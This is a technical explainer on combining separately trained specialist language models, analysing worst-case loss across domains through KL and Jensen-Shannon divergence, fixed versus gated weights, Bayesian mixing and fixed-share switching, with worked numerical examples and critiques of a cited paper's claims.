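# Worst-case robustness of combined specialist language models across domains

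## Experts, domains and how the worst case is measured

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most large models are trained in a single run on text pooled from many sources. The alternative is to train several smaller models separately, each on one kind of text, and then combine their probabilities. Worst-case robustness is how well the combined system performs on the kind of text it handles worst. This matters because nobody knows beforehand what kind of text users will bring.

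Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, built three specialist language models, one from Wikipedia, one from code in more than 30 programming languages and one from a filtered set of educational web pages. Each model is an *expert*, meaning that it is trained on one domain and stays unchanged when it is combined with the others. A *domain* is a source of text with its own probability distribution, and p is the number of experts, here three. The operator has to choose a system before seeing the mix of requests, which may be mostly code one week and mostly encyclopedia questions the next.

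### Why combine experts, and how

The oldest reason for training experts separately is to save computation. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) gave their experts a shared initial phase of training, then trained each one on its own processors with no exchange between them. At 1.3 billion parameters per expert, the second phase ran 33% more updates per second than ordinary synchronised training. Their largest system, with 64 experts, performed about as well as a single model trained on the pooled data with 2.5 times as many GPU hours. These models are small by current standards, and the saving is in training only. Running the combination can take more computation, since several experts have to process each text.

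Experts also make a system easier to change. An operator can add a medical expert without changing the code expert, but must retrain whatever sets the experts' weights. Removing an expert makes the system worse in that expert's domain. When Li and colleagues removed the expert for whichever domain they were testing, average perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 17.2 to 26.6. Removing an expert erases the domain's data completely only if the shared starting model never saw that data.

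Some owners will not share their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, give the examples of hospitals and financial firms, which privacy law bars from sending records to a model developer. Such an owner could train an expert in-house and share only its parameters, but these can still leak training data. Shi and colleagues prompted a maths expert with the openings of 10,000 of its training documents and recovered 1.6% of them nearly word for word, against 0.1% for a model that had never seen the maths data. For private records, they recommend differentially private training, which formally limits such leakage.

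There are three common ways to combine several experts into one system. The minimax theory, in which the best system is the one with the smallest worst-case loss, applies to the first.

*Averaging probabilities.* Every expert reads the text, and the system takes a weighted average of their predictions. Suppose the encyclopedia expert gives the next token probability 0.02, the code expert 0.60 and the web expert 0.10. With equal weights, the system gives it 0.24. The system can average next-token probabilities, as here, or the probabilities of complete texts, which produces a different model. The weights can be fixed, or a gate (a function of the text) can set them.

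*Averaging parameters*, also known as model merging or model soup, combines the experts into one network of the same size as each expert, so it takes little compute to run. The experts must all have been trained from the same partly trained model. When Li and colleagues skipped this shared initial training, the averaged network's perplexity ran into the thousands, even though all the experts had started from the same random parameters.

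A router, such as a classifier that reads the request, can send each request to a single expert, which answers alone. The system's performance then depends heavily on the classifier. When Shi and colleagues tried two language models as the classifier, the system scored 41.5 on maths problems with one and 21.5 with the other.

Li and colleagues compared all three on their eight training domains, at 1.3 billion parameters per expert. Averaging probabilities, with weights that changed with the text, gave a perplexity of 13.0. Averaging parameters gave 13.4 with weights fitted to each domain and 18.0 with equal weights. Using only the expert that looked best for the domain gave 13.8, and a single model with the same training budget gave 14.2. The choice of weights mattered more than the choice between averaging probabilities and parameters.

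### Loss, KL divergence and expert error

The *loss* on a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, measured in nats. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, the text has probability 0.0025, and the loss is 5.99 nats per text, or 1.50 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Per-text and per-token losses are easy to confuse and differ by a large factor. For example, Cortes and colleagues use texts of 128 tokens and report losses near 5 nats per token, which is about 640 nats per text.

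Raw loss is a poor way to compare domains, because some text is harder to predict than other text whatever the model. The *KL divergence* removes this inherent difficulty. For a domain with true distribution P and a model Q it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

the average extra loss from using Q in place of P. Say a domain has only two texts, each with probability 0.5, and the model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The model's average loss is 0.92 nats per text, the best possible is 0.69, and the divergence is the difference, 0.22 nats after rounding.

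Subtracting the unavoidable loss can change which domain counts as the weakest. For example, code might have an unavoidable loss of 200 nats per text and web pages 450. If a system adds 9 nats on code and 4 on web pages, web pages have the higher raw loss, 454 against 209, but code has the higher divergence. Cortes and colleagues choose KL divergence because the unavoidable loss changes with the mix of domains, so minimising the worst raw loss is a different problem from minimising the worst divergence.

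An expert's *error*, written ε, is its KL divergence from its own domain. If the code expert adds 3 nats per text to the unavoidable loss on code, its ε is 3. The size of ε depends on the choice of true distribution. In their theory, Cortes and colleagues use the empirical distribution, which spreads the probability over the collected texts and gives every other text zero. Each of their small experts trained on 80,000 texts. If those texts are all different, the unavoidable loss is only log 80,000, or 11.3 nats per text. An expert with a loss of 5 nats per token on them then has an ε of roughly 629 nats per text. Their worked example uses much smaller errors, 0.01 and 0.5. The theorems hold for any ε, but in a real system like this ε is likely to be far larger than effects of a nat or so, such as the log p loss that a fixed average can add.

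### Domain shares and the Jensen-Shannon identity

The *domain shares* λ are the proportions of the test data that come from each domain. With three domains, the second being code, λ = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) means that 80% of the test data is code. If the domains have distributions $P_1,\dots,P_p$, the test data follow the mixture $P_\lambda=\sum_k\lambda_kP_k$. The *worst-case loss* of a system is its highest KL divergence from $P_\lambda$ over all the shares that the test data might have.

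To relate the mixture to its parts one needs a measure of how different the domains are. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is the average KL divergence of the domains from their own mixture:

$$\mathrm{JSD}_\lambda=\sum_k\lambda_k\,D(P_k\,\|\,P_\lambda).$$

The divergence is zero when the domains in the mix are identical. Its maximum is the entropy of the shares, $-\sum_k\lambda_k\log\lambda_k$, which it reaches when no text could have come from more than one domain. For two equally common domains, the maximum is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If one of them produces text *a* 90% of the time and text *b* 10%, and the other does the reverse, the divergence is 0.37 nats. For three equal shares, the maximum is log 3, or 1.10 nats. Real domains probably come close to it, since 128 tokens are usually enough to tell code from prose, though encyclopedia articles and educational web pages are harder to separate.

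Now take any model Q and average its divergences from the separate domains, weighted by their shares. Inside the logarithm, split the ratio in two:

$$\frac{P_k(x)}{Q(x)}=\frac{P_k(x)}{P_\lambda(x)}\cdot\frac{P_\lambda(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The first factor contributes $\sum_k\lambda_kD(P_k\,\|\,P_\lambda)$, which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The second does not depend on k apart from the weight $\lambda_kP_k(x)$, and those weights add up to $P_\lambda(x)$, so it contributes $D(P_\lambda\,\|\,Q)$. Hence

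$$\sum_k\lambda_k\,D(P_k\,\|\,Q)=D(P_\lambda\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{JSD}_\lambda.$$

The derivation holds for any Q whose probabilities sum to one, whether Q is a single model, a fixed average of experts, a gated combination or a perfect copy of the mixture. For any such Q, $D(P_\lambda\,\|\,Q)$ cannot be negative, so the average divergence over domains is at least the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With three equally common domains that share no texts, every model has an average divergence of at least 1.10 nats per text, because it assigns probabilities without advance information about which domain a text will come from.

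A central claim of Cortes and colleagues is that the Jensen-Shannon term, which they label "Interference", is a barrier for single models that a gated combination of experts escapes. But the identity sets the same lower bound for the gated combination, and Cortes and colleagues themselves apply that bound to the gate when they prove that a robust gate exists. They also claim that the gate is guaranteed to beat a single model whenever the largest ε is below the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This claim compares the single model's average over separate domains (the left side of the identity) with the gate's divergence from the mixture (the first term on the right). When both systems are measured the same way, the Jensen-Shannon term is equal for both and cancels. A gate may still do better because its experts fit their domains better, but the identity gives no reason to expect that.

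### The worst mixture is a single domain

Rearranging the identity shows that a system's divergence from the mixture is its average divergence over the domains minus a term that is never negative. The average cannot exceed its largest member, so no mixture can be worse than the worst single domain. Convexity leads to the same result. The function t log t is convex and the shares enter $P_\lambda$ linearly, so $D(P_\lambda\,\|\,Q)$ is a convex function of the shares. On the set of all possible shares, a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner, where one domain has the whole share.

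Suppose a system's divergence is 2 nats per text on encyclopedia articles, 9 on code and 4 on web pages, and the domains share no texts.

| Shares (encyclopedia, code, web) | Average over domains | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Divergence from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5.00 | 1.10 | 3.90 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 7.80 | 0.64 | 7.16 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |

The worst case is therefore the largest of p numbers, and no search over mixtures is necessary. Cortes and colleagues use this to turn their minimax problem into one that standard algorithms can handle. Taking the largest number assumes that the test data could be all code. If an operator is sure that code will never exceed 80%, the worst case is lower, here 7.50 nats at 80% code and 20% web pages.

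A balanced test set measures the quantity in the first row, and the value of 3.90 gives little indication that the divergence on code is 9 nats. A balanced test can also rank two systems in the wrong order. A second system with a divergence of 5.5 nats on every domain would score 4.40 and look worse than the first, although its worst case is 5.5 nats rather than 9.

Choosing a system by its mean benchmark score can also favour one that is much weaker in a particular domain. Shi and colleagues combined a general web-text model with experts for maths, code and educational text, and tested it on eight groups of tasks. Of the earlier combination methods they tried, averaging probabilities as in Branch-Train-Merge had the best mean, 43.4, but it scored 21.2 on maths, where the maths expert alone scored 50.4. The better of their two routers had a lower mean, 40.8, but never fell more than 10 points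 short of the best individual model on any group, while averaging probabilities fell 29 points short on maths. These are task scores, not divergences, and each subtask had only 100 questions, but a 29-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error.

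## How a fixed average gives one domain too little probability

A fixed average uses the same expert weights for every text, and the weights sum to one. Raising the code expert's weight therefore means lowering another expert's, which increases the loss in that expert's domain. How much the loss increases depends on whether the system averages the probabilities of complete texts or of single tokens.

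### The loss from a small weight

Let $\pi_k$ be the distribution of expert k and $w_k$ its weight. The whole-text average gives a text x the probability $Q(x)=\sum_j w_j\pi_j(x)$. Suppose that the domains do not overlap, meaning that no text can come from more than one of them, and that each expert gives zero probability to texts from the other domains. On a text from domain k, only the k-th term of the sum is left, so $Q(x)=w_k\pi_k(x)$ and

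$$D(P_k\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P_k(x)\log\frac{P_k(x)}{w_k\,\pi_k(x)}=\varepsilon_k-\log w_k.$$

Averaging therefore adds $-\log w_k$ to the expert's own error. The added error is 0.69 nats per text at a weight of 1/2 and 3.91 nats at 0.02, and it grows without limit as the weight approaches zero.

Theorem 3.2 of Cortes and colleagues gives the lowest worst-case loss that any choice of fixed weights can reach. Call the worst-case loss δ. Every domain then satisfies $\varepsilon_k-\log w_k\le\delta$, which rearranges to $w_k\ge e^{\varepsilon_k-\delta}$. Summing over the experts gives 1 on the left, because the weights sum to one, and $e^{-\delta}\sum_k e^{\varepsilon_k}$ on the right. Hence

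$$\delta\;\ge\;\log\sum_{k=1}^p e^{\varepsilon_k}.$$

The weights $w_k=e^{\varepsilon_k}/\sum_j e^{\varepsilon_j}$ reach this bound. They are larger for experts with larger errors, by just enough to make $\varepsilon_k-\log w_k$ the same on every domain.

With three experts whose errors are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 nats per text, the losses come out as follows.

| Weights | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Worst case |
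|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.286, 0.286, 0.427 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 4.41 | 4.41 |

The third row shows the result when an operator sets the weights to each domain's share of current requests and 2% of those requests come from the third domain. Cortes and colleagues prove that when the weights equal the domain shares, the divergence from the mixture is at most the average expert error, which here is 0.108 nats per text. The operator measures about 0.11 nats while the mix holds, but 4.41 nats on a day when every request comes from the third domain.

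Such small errors make the weights look more important than they usually are, since real experts can have errors of several hundred nats per text. If three experts have errors of 600, 610 and 640, equal weights give losses of 601.1, 611.1 and 641.1. The minimax weights put almost all the weight on the third expert and only about $e^{-40}$ on the first, which brings the loss in all three domains to 640. This lowers the loss in the weakest domain by 1.1 nats per text but raises it by 39 and 29 in the other two, a trade few operators would want. The worst-case loss with equal weights is the largest error plus log p, and no fixed weights can get below the largest error, so equal weights are never more than log p above the best possible worst case. They are the more sensible default for long texts.

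The theorem also needs a stronger assumption than the stated one, which is only that the datasets have no texts in common. The proof relies on each expert giving zero probability to the other experts' texts, and the bound can fail otherwise. Suppose one domain consists of the single text *a* and the other of the single text *b*, and both experts give each text probability 0.5. Each expert has an error of log 2 (0.69 nats), so the theorem would put the worst-case loss at log 4 (1.39 nats) or more. But any fixed average of these two experts also gives each text probability 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 nats on both domains.

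Real language models give every text some probability, so the assumption that the experts don't overlap never holds exactly, but it is a good approximation for long texts. If another expert's loss on a text is only 0.1 nats per token higher than the right expert's, then over 128 tokens it gives the text a probability about 360,000 times smaller, and its contribution to the average is negligible. The upper limit on the loss, $\varepsilon_k-\log w_k$, holds whether or not the experts overlap, because the average is always at least $w_k\pi_k(x)$.

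### Loss that no model can avoid

Much of the 1.35 nats in the example has nothing to do with the weights being fixed. Let Q be any model that satisfies the *normalisation constraint*, meaning that its probabilities over all texts sum to one, such as a single model or a gated combination, and let $S_k$ be the set of texts that domain k can produce. If these sets do not overlap, the probabilities $Q(S_1),\dots,Q(S_p)$ sum to at most one, so at least one of them is 1/p or less. On that domain, splitting Q into the probability of the set and the probabilities within it gives

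$$D(P_k\,\|\,Q)=-\log Q(S_k)+D\big(P_k\,\|\,Q(\cdot\,|\,S_k)\big)\;\ge\;\log p.$$

With three domains, this equals the 1.10 nats per text that the Jensen-Shannon identity gives. Cortes and colleagues introduce the gate to overcome the limit in Theorem 3.2, but a gate can recover at most the other 0.25 nats.

A gate can sometimes eliminate all of the loss caused by the experts' errors. Suppose each of three domains has two equally likely texts, and its expert gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so its error is 0.22 nats, as before. The best fixed average has a loss of 1.32 nats on every domain. A gate can give the right expert a weight of 0.208 on the first text and 0.833 on the second, and give the remaining weight to experts that assign the text zero probability. All six texts then have probability 1/6, and the loss is log 3, or 1.10 nats, on every domain.

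The log p limit is a special case of a theorem about data compression. In universal coding, an engineer designs a code for files without knowing which of several sources will produce them. A codeword of L bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$, and a receiver can decode the files only if these probabilities sum to at most one, which is the normalisation constraint again. The *redundancy* of a code on a source is its average excess length over the shortest possible, and this equals the KL divergence of the corresponding model, in bits. Davisson defined the minimax redundancy as the lowest worst-case redundancy of any code. Feder and Merhav (1998), in *Hierarchical Universal Coding*, credit Gallager with the first proof that it equals the capacity of a channel whose input is the choice of source and whose output is the file. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) also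 credits Ryabko. The reference list of *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) dates Gallager's unpublished manuscript to September 1976.

That capacity is the largest possible mutual information between the source and the file, and for a given set of domain shares the mutual information is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For language models, with loss measured per text, the redundancy-capacity theorem is thus

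$$\min_Q\,\max_k\,D(P_k\,\|\,Q)\;=\;\max_\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}_\lambda.$$

One half follows from the Jensen-Shannon identity, because the worst divergence is at least the average over domains. For the other half, let $\lambda^*$ be the shares that maximise the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and let the model be the mixture $P_{\lambda^*}$. The derivative of $\mathrm{JSD}_\lambda$ with respect to $\lambda_k$ is $D(P_k\,\|\,P_\lambda)-1$. At the maximum, moving share from one domain to another cannot increase $\mathrm{JSD}_\lambda$, so $D(P_k\,\|\,P_{\lambda^*})$ is the same for every domain with a positive share and no larger for the rest. The average of these divergences, weighted by $\lambda^*$, is the maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence, so none of them exceeds it.

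Unlike the counting argument, the theorem also covers overlapping domains. The earlier pair of domains produce the same two texts in opposite proportions, 90% and 10%. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is largest at equal shares, so the unavoidable loss is 0.37 nats per text.

The model that reaches the minimum is a fixed whole-text average of the true distributions. If the experts were perfect, no gate could have a lower worst-case loss than the best fixed average. Merhav and Feder (1995), in *A strong version of the redundancy-capacity theorem of universal coding*, proved more generally that, for any code, some fixed mixture of the sources does at least as well on every source. A gate over whole texts can therefore improve on a well-chosen fixed average only by correcting the experts' errors.

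In the same paper, Merhav and Feder showed that the worst-case limit holds approximately for most sources, with "most" measured by the weights that achieve the capacity. For non-overlapping domains, this follows because a model whose loss on a domain is more than c nats below log p must give that domain more than $e^c/p$ of its probability, and fewer than $p\,e^{-c}$ domains can have that much. Li and colleagues' largest system has 64 experts, so log p is 4.16. If its 64 domains did not overlap, any model could have a loss below 2.16 nats per text on at most eight of them.

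Feder and Merhav's later paper studies classes of sources, some richer than others. In a richer class, an engineer who knows the class but not the source has to accept more redundancy. When the class can be identified from the data, the lowest redundancy a code can achieve for most sources is that of the class itself plus the logarithm of one over the class's weight. This sum has the same form as $\varepsilon_k-\log w_k$, but Feder and Merhav suggest smaller weights for richer classes, where the added term is small relative to the redundancy of the class. The minimax weights instead favour the expert with the largest error, because they equalise the total loss. For errors in the hundreds of nats, Feder and Merhav's aim of keeping the added term proportionally small seems better.

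### When only the answer is scored

So far the loss has covered the complete text. In many uses the user supplies a prompt and only the answer matters, in which case the log p term can disappear.

Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, give two small examples in which every expert is perfect on its own domain and every fixed average of them does badly. These experts predict a label from an input and do not model the input. In the first example there are two inputs, *a* and *b*. One domain always pairs *a* with the label 0, and its expert predicts 0 for any input. The other always pairs *b* with the label 1, and its expert predicts 1 for any input. If the first expert has weight α, the average predicts 1 − α whatever the input. On an equal mix of the two domains, its squared loss is

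$$\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2+\tfrac12\alpha^2\;\ge\;\tfrac14,$$

with equality at α = 1/2. Hoffman and colleagues state the loss as exactly 1/4, but their proof shows that it is at least 1/4. At α = 0.8 it is 0.34.

The second example uses log loss and has p domains. Domain k contains only the input $x_k$ with the label $y_k$, and its expert gives $y_k$ probability one for any input. A fixed average gives $y_k$ the probability $\alpha_k$, so its loss on domain k is $-\log\alpha_k$. Equal weights minimize the worst-case loss, which is then $\log p$.

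This is the same number as in Theorem 3.2 with perfect experts, but here the loss is avoidable. In both examples each input occurs in only one domain, so a system that picks the right expert from the input has no loss. The fixed average fails because its weights do not depend on the input. If all p domains shared one input and differed only in the label, a loss of log p would be unavoidable, since any predictor must give some label a probability of at most 1/p.

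The two cases fit together once the loss on a text is split into the loss on the prompt x and the loss on the answer y:

$$D\big(P_k(x,y)\,\|\,Q(x,y)\big)=D\big(P_k(x)\,\|\,Q(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_k}\,D\big(P_k(y|x)\,\|\,Q(y|x)\big).$$

When the prompt reveals the domain, the unavoidable loss of log p can fall entirely on the prompt. Suppose the experts in the second example were language models that also predicted the input, so that expert k gave the pair $(x_k,y_k)$ probability one. Their equal-weight average gives each pair probability 1/p. The conditional probability of $y_k$ given $x_k$ is still one, so the answer has no loss. A fixed average over complete texts therefore avoids the loss on the answer that a fixed average of answer probabilities incurs. Ordinary classifiers give no probability for their input, so Hoffman and colleagues use the distribution-weighted rule, which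 sets the weights using a separate estimate of how common the input is in each domain.

Real prompts mostly fall between these extremes. A half-written Python function leaves little doubt about the domain, but "Explain quicksort" could be followed by an encyclopedia paragraph or a block of code. The loss on the answer is between zero and log p, depending on how much uncertainty the prompt leaves about the domain.

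### Averaging whole texts and averaging tokens

A per-token average applies the same fixed weights to the experts' next-token probabilities at every token. Cortes and colleagues call the whole-text version a "mixture of products" and the per-token version a "product of mixtures". The second term also covers weights that change from token to token. The two versions can behave very differently even with the same experts and weights.

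A counting task that Cortes and colleagues use to test their gate shows the difference. The vocabulary has 100 tokens, the numbers 0 to 99, and each text is ten tokens long. The first token is random. In one domain each later token is one higher than the one before, and in the other it is one lower, with 99 and 0 treated as neighbours. Suppose each domain has an ideal expert, which gives the first token probability 1/100 and each later token probability 1 when the text counts in its direction.

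The upward expert gives the text 7, 8, 9, ..., 16 probability 1/100, and the downward expert gives it zero. An equal-weight whole-text average gives it 1/200, so the extra loss compared with the upward expert is log 2, or 0.69 nats per text. In the per-token average, the experts agree on the first token, but at each of the next nine steps the upward expert gives the right token probability one and the downward expert gives it zero. The average is 1/2 at each of these steps, so the extra loss is 9 log 2, or 6.24 nats per text. Changing the weights would only lower the loss in one domain by raising it in the other.

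The per-token average puts most of its probability on texts that belong to neither domain. After any first token, the text can go up or down at each of nine steps, which makes 512 equally likely texts. Only two of them keep to one direction, so 99.6% of the probability is on texts that neither expert could generate. The whole-text average gives those texts no probability.

The gap also grows with length. At 128 tokens, the per-token average would lose 127 log 2, or 88 nats, per text, while the whole-text average would still lose 0.69. Real experts agree on many tokens, such as the end of a common word, and the per-token average loses nothing there. But it loses close to $-\log w_k$ at each token where the right expert is confident and the others give that token almost no probability. With a weight of 0.02, that is 3.9 nats per such token. With the same weight, a whole-text average loses at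 most 3.9 nats over the whole text, or 0.03 nats per token over 128 tokens.

### Updating the weights by Bayes' rule

The whole-text average may seem to require the finished text before it can give any probabilities, but it can also generate text one token at a time. Write $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position t. The probability of the next token is the probability of the longer text divided by that of the shorter one:

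$$Q(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\pi_k(x_{<t})\,\pi_k(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})}{\sum_j w_j\,\pi_j(x_{<t})}=\sum_k w_k(x_{<t})\,\pi_k(x_t\,|\,x_{<t}),$$

where

$$w_k(x_{<t})=\frac{w_k\,\pi_k(x_{<t})}{\sum_j w_j\,\pi_j(x_{<t})}.$$

The last expression is Bayes' rule. The starting weight $w_k$ is the prior probability that the text comes from expert k, and $w_k(x_{<t})$ is the posterior probability after the tokens so far. A whole-text average is therefore the same model as a per-token mixture whose weights follow Bayes' rule. After each token, the system multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert assigned to the token, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

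In the earlier example, three equally weighted experts give a token the probabilities 0.02, 0.60 and 0.10, which average 0.24. After the token appears, the weights become 0.03, 0.83 and 0.14. If the experts give the next token the same three probabilities, the new weighted average is 0.51, whereas a per-token average with fixed weights would still be 0.24.

In the counting task, both experts give the first token the same probability, so their weights stay at one half each. The second token shows the direction of counting. It has probability 1/2 under the average, which causes the log 2 loss, and from then on the correct expert has all the weight. An ideal single model would also lose log 2 once, because from the third token on it can tell the direction from the two preceding tokens.

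This kind of mixing requires no training beyond training the experts. A system that already computes every expert's next-token probabilities only needs to keep p running totals. In the terminology of expert systems, this method is a router because it sets the weights from the tokens seen so far. When the prompt makes the domain clear, nearly all the weight is on one expert before the answer begins, so the starting weights hardly affect the answer.

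### How much a gate can gain over equal weights

The equal-weight whole-text average is also hard for a gate to beat. Let $q(x)=\frac1p\sum_k\pi_k(x)$ be this average, and let $\pi_g(x)=\sum_k g(x,k)\,\pi_k(x)$ be a combination in which a gate sets the weights after reading the complete text. No weight can exceed one, so

$$\pi_g(x)\;\le\;\sum_k\pi_k(x)\;=\;p\,q(x).$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by the length T gives

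$$\frac{-\log q(x)}{T}\;\le\;\frac{-\log\pi_g(x)}{T}+\frac{\log p}{T}.$$

The equal-weight average is thus within (log p)/T nats per token of any gate over whole texts. The inequality holds for each text separately, so it holds for every domain and for any domain shares. It also holds for a gate that violates the normalisation constraint, because the proof only requires each weight to be at most one.

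Cortes and colleagues derive $\pi_g(x)\le p\,q(x)$ as a step in sampling from the gated model, but it also limits how much their gate can improve on an equal-weight average of the same experts. With three experts and texts of 128 tokens, the limit is 0.0086 nats per token. With 64 experts it would be 0.032. In the counting task, with two experts and only ten tokens, it is 0.069, so a gate could help more on such short texts. If a gated system beats a single model by much more than the limit for its number of experts and text length, nearly all of the advantage comes from the experts, and the equal-weight average would show it too. That average is therefore the natural baseline for a trained gate. In their main comparison on real data, Cortes and colleagues test the gate against the individual experts, a single model and a standard mixture-of-experts network, but not against this average.

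The inequality does not cover routers that change the weights within a text, and such routers can do much better on texts that switch between domains. For example, an article might have 64 tokens of prose followed by 64 of code, with a loss of 3 nats per token for the suitable expert and 6 for the other. Each expert's loss on the article is then 576 nats, so every whole-text average of the two and every gate over whole texts also has a loss of 576. In the whole-text average, Bayes' rule moves practically all the weight to the prose expert by the halfway point, and the weights become equal again only at the last token. A router that switched experts at the right moment would have a loss of 384. Even the per-token average with equal weights, the weaker method in the counting task, would have a loss of about 467, because its loss at each token exceeds the better expert's by at most log 2.

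## Tasks that no single expert covers

Better weights help only when at least one expert predicts the text well. If a cat expert and a dog expert both poorly predict an article comparing cats with dogs, as they may, no weighting of the two will predict it well. The remedy depends on why the experts fail. The text may change domain partway through, each expert may have learned only part of the information needed to predict the next word, or none of them may have learned the necessary facts.

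### The range of a weighted average

A weighted average always lies between the smallest and the largest of the numbers averaged. Whatever weights a gate chooses for a text x,

$$\min_k\pi_k(x)\;\le\;\pi_g(x)\;\le\;\max_k\pi_k(x).$$

A gate's loss on a text therefore cannot be lower than that of the best expert for that text. A router, which can change the weights at every token, has the same limit at each token, so its loss on a text of T tokens satisfies

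$$-\log\pi(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_k\big[-\log\pi_k(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})\big].$$

Before training anything, an operator can compute both limits by running the experts on sample texts from the new task. If a single model has a lower loss than the router's limit, no weighting of these experts can match that model.

Lemma B.1 of Cortes and colleagues finds the best gate within this range when the domain shares are fixed and known. The gate has to choose a probability q(x) for each text, inside the range, so that the probabilities sum to one and $\sum_x P_\lambda(x)\log q(x)$ is as large as possible. A Lagrange multiplier μ for the sum turns this into a separate problem for each text, which is to maximise $P_\lambda(x)\log q-\mu q$. The maximum is at $q=P_\lambda(x)/\mu$. If that value lies outside the range, the nearest end of the range is best, because the function is concave. The result is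 a clipped copy of the target:

$$\pi_{g^*}(x)=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{P_\lambda(x)}{\mu},\ \min_k\pi_k(x),\ \max_k\pi_k(x)\Big),$$

with μ set so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose there are only three possible texts, one about cats, one about dogs and one comparing them.

| Text | Cat expert | Dog expert | Target | Best gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.40 | 0.495 |
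| Dogs | 0.099 | 0.900 | 0.40 | 0.495 |
| Comparison | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.010 |

The gate can give the comparison a probability of at most 0.01, the dog expert's value, so it divides the rest between the other two texts. Its divergence from the target is 0.43 nats per text, and its loss on the comparison alone is 4.61 nats. A single model trained on all three texts could match the target exactly.

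Cortes and colleagues use cats and dogs as an example of when a single model should win. They suppose that shuffling the pooled data might introduce documents that compare the two animals. The single model would learn from these documents, while the gate would have no comparison expert to use. The conclusion is right, but shuffling only reorders documents and cannot create new ones. The paper defines the test data as a mixture of the known domains, so every document comes from the cat data or the dog data. Comparison documents are a third domain without an expert, and a guarantee for mixtures of the known domains does not cover them. A single model has no assured advantage either, unless its training data include such documents.

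Optimising a gate for the known domains can increase its loss on the comparison text, because this shifts probability from that text to the ones included in the objective. If the target contains only the cat and dog texts, in equal shares, $P_\lambda$ is zero for the comparison text and the clipping formula gives it the lowest probability in its range, 0.001. The gate's loss on that text rises to 6.91 nats, while the dog expert alone has a loss of 4.61.

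This effect depends on the normalisation constraint limiting the gate, which it may not do in large systems. With three experts trained on 80,000 texts each and equal shares, each collected text has a target probability of 1/240,000. At a loss of 5 nats per token, an expert gives a 128-token text a probability of about $e^{-640}$. The target is therefore higher than any expert's probability for practically every collected text, so the best gate gives each text its highest expert probability and still has nearly all of its probability left for other texts. The lemma as stated does not cover this case, because its proof assumes that each expert's probabilities sum to one over the collected texts, whereas real language models put almost all their probability elsewhere. The gate still cannot give a text more than its highest expert probability, so the best expert's loss on each text remains the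 limit.

### Texts that change domain midway

A router's limit can be far below a gate's when the domain changes within a text. For the earlier article, which has 64 tokens of prose followed by 64 of code, the limit is 384 nats per text for a router and 576 for a gate.

Updating the weights by Bayes' rule does not close the gap, because the result is still an average of the probabilities that the experts assign to the whole text. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) shows that such an average never has a lower loss than the best single expert. During the article's prose, the code expert's weight shrinks too far.

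The *fixed-share* method keeps every expert's weight from getting too small. Herbster and Warmuth (1998) introduced it in *Tracking the Best Expert* for sequences in which different experts are best at different times. After each token, the system applies Bayes' rule, takes a fraction α of every weight and divides the total equally among the p experts:

$$w_k\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,w_k+\frac{\alpha}{p}.$$

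With two experts and α = 1/127, no weight can fall below 0.0039. Each code token is about 20 times more likely under the code expert than under the prose expert (a difference of 3 nats), so even if the code expert starts at that minimum, it has 97% of the weight after three code tokens.

The method comes with a bound on its loss for every individual text. It amounts to averaging over all possible sequences of experts, with one expert assigned to each token. A sequence that divides the text into m blocks has a prior probability of at least $p^{-m}\alpha^{m-1}(1-\alpha)^{T-m}$. Keeping only that term of the average gives

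$$L\;\le\;L_{\text{split}}+m\log p-(m-1)\log\alpha-(T-m)\log(1-\alpha),$$

where $L_{\text{split}}$ is the loss of using the chosen expert in each block. For the article, with m = 2, the last three terms add up to 7.2 nats per text. The total is at most 391 nats, compared with 576 for the whole-text average and about 467 for the equal-weight per-token average.

On a text that stays in one domain, the same settings lose at most 1.7 nats relative to the best expert. A whole-text average loses at most 0.7 nats, so protection against a change of domain adds about one nat per text to the maximum loss. With these experts, the equal-weight per-token average would lose about 82 nats on such a text.

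The operator has to choose α in advance, but the choice is not critical here, since α = 0.05 raises the bound for the article only to 395 nats. Koolen and de Rooij also describe versions that learn the switching rate or lower it over time. The method works best when the blocks are long. If prose and code alternated every four tokens, even the ideal α would give a bound of 477 nats, which is worse than the per-token average.

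The example also favors the experts, because it assumes that the code expert predicts code as well after 64 tokens of prose as after 64 tokens of code. A real code expert has had little training on code that follows prose, so its loss is likely to be higher for a while after the change.

The router that Cortes and colleagues propose can change its weights at each token, so its architecture allows it to switch between experts within a text. However, its training data contain few examples of switching, because the texts are sampled from the gated model by a procedure in which one expert generates each candidate text from beginning to end. When the researchers sampled 5,000 texts in the counting task, about 3% changed direction. A router for mixed documents would need mixed documents in its training data, or a rule such as fixed share.

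### Constraints divided between experts

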